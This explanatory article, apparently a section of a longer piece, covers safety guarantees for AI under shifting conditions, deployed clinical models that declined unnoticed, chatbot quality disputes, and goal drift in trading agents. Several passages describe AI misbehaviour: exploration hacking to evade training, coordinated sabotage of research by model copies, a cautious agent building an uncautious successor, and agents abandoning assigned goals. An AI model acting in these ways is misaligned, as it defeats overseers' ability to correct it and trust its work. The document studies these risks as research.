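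One reply is that developers can partly choose the setting the premise describes. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to design a low-stakes setting for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre. A separate checker examines each paper several times, and the company uses only papers that pass every round. Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't fit a low-stakes setting. For those, they hope to apply the same kind of training to candidate actions before the system carries them out.

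Slow feedback undermines the second premise. If each day of 10,000 refund decisions is one step and each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, then ρ is 10,000 and the shop could lose at most 3.65 million over a year. Daily retraining on complete feedback gives a bound of about 191,000, again with the constant at 1. If outcomes arrive 30 days late, the bound is 5.7 million, which is more than the shop would lose by getting every decision wrong. The bound would fall below that worst case only after 900 days.

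The shop could have staff judge each decision at once instead of waiting for the bank. This shortens the delay by relying more heavily on their judgment. Christiano similarly settles for doing well according to the best current estimate of a decision's value, because the true value may depend on facts that emerge years later.

That judge may be wrong, especially about work that people can't evaluate. Buhl and colleagues add a term for this. If the trained system still gets a share ε′ of its outputs wrong, the total loss is of order

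ρk√T + ρε′T.

With ρ = 1, k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, both terms equal 100 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term. Judges' random errors should largely cancel out during training, but if judges consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, retraining will teach the system to give it.

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge, or a model of one. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. It has not yet done so reliably when the judges had the same information, which is closer to the case of a system that simply reasons better than people do.

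Training may also fail to find the better behaviour. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well, so that training never reinforces it. They list several ways to look for this but know of no robust method, and they conclude that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques. A more ordinary problem is that gradient descent may miss the best solution. Christiano replies that this would hold back well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A shop choosing between an AI assistant and its own staff needs a different comparison, because even the best assistant that training can find may be worse than the staff.

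Finally, harm can build up in small steps. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. Every decision there is low-stakes, but things can still go badly wrong if people don't understand what each piece does. The low-stakes argument addresses this only through its third premise, under which a correct judge would mark down each harmful piece, however small.

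Buhl and colleagues count how many bad actions it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose that sabotaging a research project takes 10 bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and 0.1% of them are bad. On average, one run then contains one bad action, but ten runs contain 10, enough for sabotage. The operators therefore reset the data centre after each run so that errors from different runs cannot combine. Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

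### When one mistake is final

The low-stakes bound adds up losses, so good performance at other times can make up for a bad day. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies mistakes that nothing can make up for, such as a fatal error in surgery. In its model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step.

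Small risks compound here, as they do over any long task. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, an agent's average payoff is 0.999, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance is less than 1 in 20,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps near 1%, the agent would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.001%.

A regret of √T is no longer good enough either. Over 10,000 steps it allows a loss of 100, an average of 1% per step. That might be acceptable for refunds, but if the 1% is a chance of catastrophe, disaster is practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. This is possible even though risk can only accumulate, because the agent knows the planned number of steps T from the start and can be more careful from the first step when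 T is larger.

The agent cannot learn such caution by trial and error. In the 2025 paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent has no way to know which is which before it acts, and it can't go back afterwards.

The model therefore includes a mentor, for example a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, it sees the action that the mentor would take and takes it. It never observes a payoff, so it gets even less feedback than agents in most monitored decision processes. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own. If the mentor would succeed with probability 98% and the agent with 95%, the regret is 3 percentage points. As T grows, the agent should bring its regret towards zero while asking on a shrinking share of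 steps.

### Why asking is not enough on its own

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the share of steps on which it asks the mentor a question falls to zero. In that case, the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

The proof uses inputs drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking a question in one section gives no information about the others.

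If an agent takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and asks 1,000 questions, it asks none in at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess in those sections, so it will choose the risky action about 450,000 times. With the steepest slope in the proof, each risky action has an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

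Knowing all the inputs in advance would not help, because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern for the agent to learn. A positive result therefore needs the mentor's rule to come from a class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which rules in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no. Rules of the form "approve any refund below some amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a larger refund while refusing a smaller one.

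Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor would take in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. Write x and x′ for two inputs, π(x) for the mentor's action on x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a on x. The assumption is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, borrowing the mentor's action from x′ changes the risk by at most half a percentage point.

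Neither assumption is enough on its own. The 10,000 sections satisfy local generalisation but have no simple rule. If the rule is simple but any departure from it always causes catastrophe, the agent has to copy the mentor perfectly, which the paper also proves is impossible.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

Before it starts, the agent replaces the class of rules that the mentor might follow with a finite list that approximates it, and gives every rule on the list the same weight. It then works through each step as follows:

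1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every rule that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and looks up the action this rule proposes.
3. Among its stored cases, it finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that case is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case.
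5. If the case is close enough, it takes the proposed action without asking.

The random questions and the weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much harm each disagreement can do. For example, suppose an AI system reads X-rays and proposes no biopsy for a 3.1 mm spot. If the doctor once chose no biopsy for a similar 3 mm spot, local generalisation implies that the proposal is nearly as safe as whatever the doctor would do now. If the most similar spot for which the doctor chose no biopsy was 1 mm, the system asks the doctor, even if it has stored many 3 mm spots for which the doctor ordered a biopsy.

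The total extra risk is at most the number of disagreements times the most risk that a single disagreement can add. The agent sets a tighter threshold for a longer run, which shrinks this product. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall to zero if local generalisation holds and the mentor's rule belongs to a class that the agent knows. The class must also have either a finite VC dimension, provided that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, or a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure of simplicity, and the result then holds even if an opponent chooses every input.

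The speed depends on n, the number of features that describe a case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a question as T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, this gives:

| Number of features | Extra risk compared with the mentor | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

As with the low-stakes bound, these numbers show only the scaling, but they are still discouraging for any system whose inputs need many features. With ten features, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question would take 10⁴² steps to drop to 10%. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient, but the rate is useful only for very simple inputs.

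### Whether an agent can tell what is unfamiliar

The guarantee depends on the mentor, because if the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may do the same. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to use AI. The mentor must also be available at every step and answer before the agent acts, so a supervisor who reviews a sample of cases the next morning would not qualify.

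The agent needs a reliable measure of distance, though it doesn't need to know L. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would treat 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same case. A better measure would place them far apart. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the CoinRun test but gave the agent a mentor, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. In one set of trials, the first agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make.

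Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried using a program that detects unusual images, applying it either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of the screen. This worked better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, but no better than asking at random moments.

The researchers also trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask, which would be impossible in a real deployment. Both did far better than asking at random, so the first agent's timing could have been much better. The system given the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The system given only the first agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges.

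The likely explanation is that the first agent's internal representation didn't include the coin. If so, the training that taught it the wrong goal also removed the information it needed to detect the change. The result comes from one algorithm in one game, and agents with richer representations may do better. But it directly challenges the theory's assumption that an agent can recognise an unfamiliar case before acting on it.

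### Later extensions

The 2024 model rewards an agent only for avoiding catastrophe, so an AI surgeon could do well by never operating, if its mentor did the same. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to ordinary reward in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that ends up in "Hell" while the mentor reaches "Heaven" therefore has nearly the largest possible regret, even if it acts perfectly from then on.

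Their proof splits the gap into how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's and how much worse its actions are in those situations. Together these are at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe, so if that regret shrinks towards zero, the average loss of reward per step does too. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed a finite number of possible situations, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. The authors say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

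*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) reduces the reliance on a good mentor. Its agent pays for an expert's answer and learns how to correct it instead of taking it as final. The guarantee covers both poor choices about when to ask and errors made while learning the corrections. It assumes that one fixed model per expert can describe the best corrections in every situation.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. If it acts, the reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They prove that an agent which always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret, and that if every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can bring the average regret to zero, because the agent has no inputs on which it can safely start learning.

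Their algorithm draws a boundary around familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the inputs into small cells and acts in each one until it has evidence that acting there does harm. This relies on their assumption that rewards change gradually with the input, so mistakes near familiar cases are bad but not disastrous. The agent gets feedback only when it acts.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose caution is built into its beliefs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a huge loss possible. As long as it collects high rewards in familiar circumstances, the loss seems less and less likely. When something new happens, the agent can't rule out the loss, and its estimate of future reward falls. Once the estimate drops to −1, a mentor takes over. If the imagined loss is 999, a 0.2% chance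 of suffering it from then on is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random moments, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it will never be the first to cause any event that a short enough computer program can recognise. So if such a program can recognise a certain kind of disaster, and the mentors would never cause it, the agent won't either. The imagined loss has to double for every extra bit of program length, so protection against events that only a long program can recognise requires an extremely cautious agent.

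No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, because its beliefs cover every environment that a program could simulate. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it would hand over control before achieving something its mentors never could. And it might build a successor that lacks the same caution, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

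## Deployed systems whose decline went unnoticed

Mistakes in deployed systems have gone unnoticed for weeks or even years, sometimes because nobody compared the system's outputs with what happened next. Hospitals have the best-documented cases because they record each patient's outcome, though not always quickly. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months, found that outcomes were usually available within hours or days in acute care but took weeks in diagnosis and imaging.

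### A sepsis alert that was weak from the start

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

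*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Just 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

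Most of the gap comes from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that treatment had begun, which doesn't help the doctor who just ordered it. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

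So the model was never as useful as its published accuracy suggested, and it had not declined. Its developer had tested it against a proxy. Hospitals could have found this in their own records, but they commonly adopt such tools without a local check, and about three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan study. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from a combined cohort of 922,754.

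### When the pandemic changed the patients

A real shift later affected the same model at the same hospital. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the problem to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a form of concept shift. Before the pandemic, a fever was stronger evidence of bacterial sepsis than it was on a ward full of COVID-19 patients.

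*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the alerts had risen. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on a typical day, and the model raised alerts for 953 of them, or 9%. Three weeks after that case, they had 6,634 patients, and the model raised alerts for 1,363, or 21%.

Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have covered only 14% of the remaining patients, so the fall in patient numbers can't explain the full rise to 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from newly ill patients or from model errors. The study did not measure accuracy, so the split between the two is unknown.

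Nurses noticed the false alarms quickly because each one interrupted their work. A missed case of sepsis draws no attention until the patient gets worse, and even then staff may not think about the missing alert. Wong, Otles and colleagues found the 1,709 missed cases only by reviewing old records.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so one hospital's threshold would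 work badly at another.

These figures may still overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the figures omit untreated sepsis. They also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, and at Michigan those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

Hospitals kept using the original model after a fault in it was published. All four health systems, including Michigan, used it for live alerts until the new version replaced it, which happened at Michigan in late 2024. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

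### A decline that accuracy did not show

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses an algorithm to rank more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. VA offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same version of the algorithm to each year from 2016 to 2020. The share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimate that the algorithm wrongly flagged 18,288 more people. They found no significant decline before the pandemic.

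Their figures, as shares of all veterans scored, show why a common measure missed it:

| Year of score | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Rightly not flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.82% | 8.17% | 1.94% | 88.05% | 89.87% |
| 2020 | 1.42% | 8.57% | 1.54% | 88.45% | 89.87% |

The extra false alarms offset the fall in missed cases, so accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. The AUC was stable too.

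The share of correct flags fell almost entirely because a smaller proportion of veterans were admitted or died, and very little because of worse ranking. The VA always flags 10% of veterans, but in the table the share who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In 2016 the algorithm caught 48% of the veterans who had one of these outcomes. If it had kept catching 48%, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. The predicted risks did, however, become less reliable for the veterans with the highest scores.

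The VA also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative-care visit, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But among those who had a visit, the share wrongly flagged as high-risk rose from 61% to 69%. Someone who watched only the visit rate would have concluded that the programme was still reaching much the same kind of patient.

### How a successful warning spoils its own labels

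All of these studies evaluate a model by what happened to patients, which is misleading when a warning works. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose 60 in every 1,000 patients would deteriorate under ordinary care. A model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and the treatment prevents three out of four cases. Thirty patients still deteriorate, 10 of them flagged and 20 missed. In the records, only 10% of the flags appear correct, when the true figure is 40%, and the model appears to have caught 10 of 30 cases, when it caught 40 of 60. A hospital that relied on these records might scrap the model even though its flags led to treatment that prevented 30 cases.

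Retraining can make matters worse. Most patients with the warning signs now do well because the first model prompted doctors to treat them early, so a new model learns that the signs are fairly harmless. Doctors who rely on the new model will stop treating those patients early. Unlike with selective labels, no outcomes are missing, but each label records what happened after the first model had changed the patient's care.

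Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate retraining a death-prediction model on patients whose treatment it had influenced. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. With the threshold always set to catch 90% of deaths, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, after a single retraining.

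One model could also make another less accurate. If a hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and then trained one to predict death, the second lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some deaths. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models trained on later data did worse than the originals in every scenario. The ranges are wide because the losses depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data.

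These results are awkward because regular retraining is the standard remedy for distribution shift. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions affected. A hospital could also withhold alerts from a random group of patients to get labels that the alerts haven't influenced, but that is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts.

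Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction instead. Let D stand for deterioration and A for an alert, and let C be the change in the overall rate of deterioration that the model has caused. The share of alerts that would have been correct without treatment is then

P(D | A) − C / P(A).

In the example above, the model cut deterioration from 6% of patients to 3%, so C is −0.03. The formula gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, which is the true figure. In their simulations, the uncorrected figure was about 65% too low once the alerts had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, although the model had not changed. C is hard to estimate because the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works for the patients who receive it, and it can't test whether it has recorded every relevant difference between treated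 and untreated patients.

A fall in measured performance after launch may be a sign of success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also look accurate while it does harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom the model expects to die, more of those patients will die, and its predictions will appear correct.

### Whether models age

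Medical cases get published partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how common decline is. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for decline systematically. They tested four standard types of model, including a small neural network, on each of 32 sets of dated records on weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it on data from a random interval later, and divided its error on the later data by its error at the start.

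"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" (Vela et al., 2022) reports a decline in 91% of the model and dataset pairs tested. Some models got worse gradually. Others worked well for a year or more and then failed abruptly, and in some the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. A neural network trained on one dataset began to fail after a year, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to when it needs retraining.

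The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse, and it doesn't measure the typical size of the decline. It comes from simulated use of fairly simple models that predict numbers, so it can't be used as a rate for language models or for systems whose owners update them. Vela and colleagues also present ageing as separate from drift in the data, because they chose datasets without abrupt changes. But the average error of a model with fixed parameters can rise only if the mix of inputs or the right answers change, perhaps in a way that a plot of the data doesn't reveal.

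A model can also get worse on one measure and not another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on data from the next six years. Its AUC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. That error would have been a serious problem for someone allocating beds, but not for a nurse deciding which patient to see first.

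### The dispute over ChatGPT

It is harder to tell whether a chatbot has got worse than whether a hospital's AI system has, because the company behind a chatbot seldom learns whether an answer was right, while a hospital usually learns what happened to a patient.

In 2023 many users believed that ChatGPT had become worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its computer programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

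Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that these tests showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and only the default answer had changed. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly even when the program was correct.

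Chen and colleagues repeated the first test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. The reply was right that the original numbers greatly exaggerated the loss. Still, a business that fed GPT-4's code straight into other software would have found that the code stopped working in June, regardless of the model's capabilities.

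### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025 users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs | From 4 September |
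| Corrupted output | 25 August | Occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | Sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 and 12 September |

Anthropic had not retrained the models, unlike in the case of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update earlier that year.

The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. This made their reports look contradictory.

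Anthropic had several sources of feedback, including benchmarks, spot checks, trial releases to small groups and users' complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, because it could not at first distinguish the rise in complaints from normal variation. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

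A standard test could have revealed little at first. If the misrouting spoiled half the answers it affected, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. On a 500-question test where a model normally scores 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. When misrouting reached 16% of requests, accuracy would have fallen by 8 points, but only a test run on the same servers as customers' requests could have detected this. Anthropic said it would begin running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

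The compiler fault was even harder to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run just before and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed within months. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to reduce long waits. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, so the model continued working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. On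 16 April the company added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

Anthropic made the first of these changes deliberately. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company told users about the change, but users disagreed that the trade-off was worthwhile, and it restored the old default after about five weeks.

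The other two passed Anthropic's checks. The memory bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of which existed only in the staff's version, made it hard to reproduce. The writing limit passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

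One outside estimate of the overall damage was far higher. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 3%, which measures the effect of a single instruction. Nolan also reports that many customers felt Anthropic had at first blamed them for the problem.

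Anthropic credits users with finding the faults, especially those who sent reports through the tool or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Its own staff used Claude Code every day, but often a different version from the one customers had. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public release.

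## Drift over a long task or conversation

The memory bug in Claude Code made a model lose track of its reasons, although nobody had changed the model. This was possible because a language model's output depends on its context as well as its parameters. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any tool results. Each new message or tool result changes the context, so an agent can behave differently at step 200 than at step 1 with the same parameters.

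As a context grows, the instructions tend to become a small and distant part of the text. When the text gets too long for the model, the surrounding software usually replaces the older parts with a summary, which may omit an instruction. The record of the agent's own actions also tends to get longer, and because language models tend to continue patterns in their input, the agent can repeat an early mistake.

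Suppose the shop's assistant gets 2% of the first 100 requests in a session wrong and 10% of the next 100. A pilot with sessions of 100 requests would show an error rate of 2%. After launch, with sessions of 200, the rate would be 6%, even if the kind of requests stayed the same.

### A simulated investment fund

Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned objective during a single task. In *Technical Report*, Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it by having four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and traded shares with simulated tools. Every stock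 suited only one of the two goals, so the trades showed which goal the agent was following.

The experiment had four settings:

| Setting | What the agent faced |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Its goal, an empty portfolio and no pressure |
| Pressure | 30 quarters of news and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered a change, plus distracting questions |
| Goal switching | A first phase of up to 64 quarters in which it pursued the other goal as a temporary means, then 10 quarters in which it had to return to its main goal |
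| Both | Goal switching, with pressure in the last 10 quarters |

In the third setting, for example, the agent might have to make money until the fund passed $5 billion and then start cutting emissions. It had to notice for itself when the fund reached that point.

The goal drift score compares the agent's trades with its own baseline. Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that the agent put into the right stocks in the baseline, and φ_e the share in the test. The score is

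φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if that is negative. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The missing 20% in the baseline doesn't count against it. In the goal-switching settings, a second score measured failure to sell, as the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus the same share in the baseline. The researchers averaged each score over 20 runs.

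When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction, since a human manager might also give some weight to emails from the fund's stakeholders.

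Goal switching caused drift even with the strong prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. It failed to sell a few of them, but only in the hardest conditions. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones, although their instructions required both. A supervisor who looked only at new purchases would have underestimated the drift.

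The researchers also asked each agent at the end which goal it was following. When goal switching was combined with pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Asking the agents would therefore have revealed much of this drift, unlike in the trading-voyage experiment, where a model still endorsed the charter it had stopped following.

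### Distance from the instructions, or imitation

Arike and colleagues tested two main explanations for the drift after goal switching. One is that the goal loses influence because it is far back in the text, in which case any filler of the same length should cause as much drift. To test this, they replaced the whole temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower and rose only slightly with length, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

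The other explanation is that agents imitate what they have already done. To test this, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with random strings. An agent that continued this pattern would produce nonsense and make no trades, which would give it the maximum score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in earlier tests tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The test also involves copying gibberish, which is quite different from taking up a rival goal.

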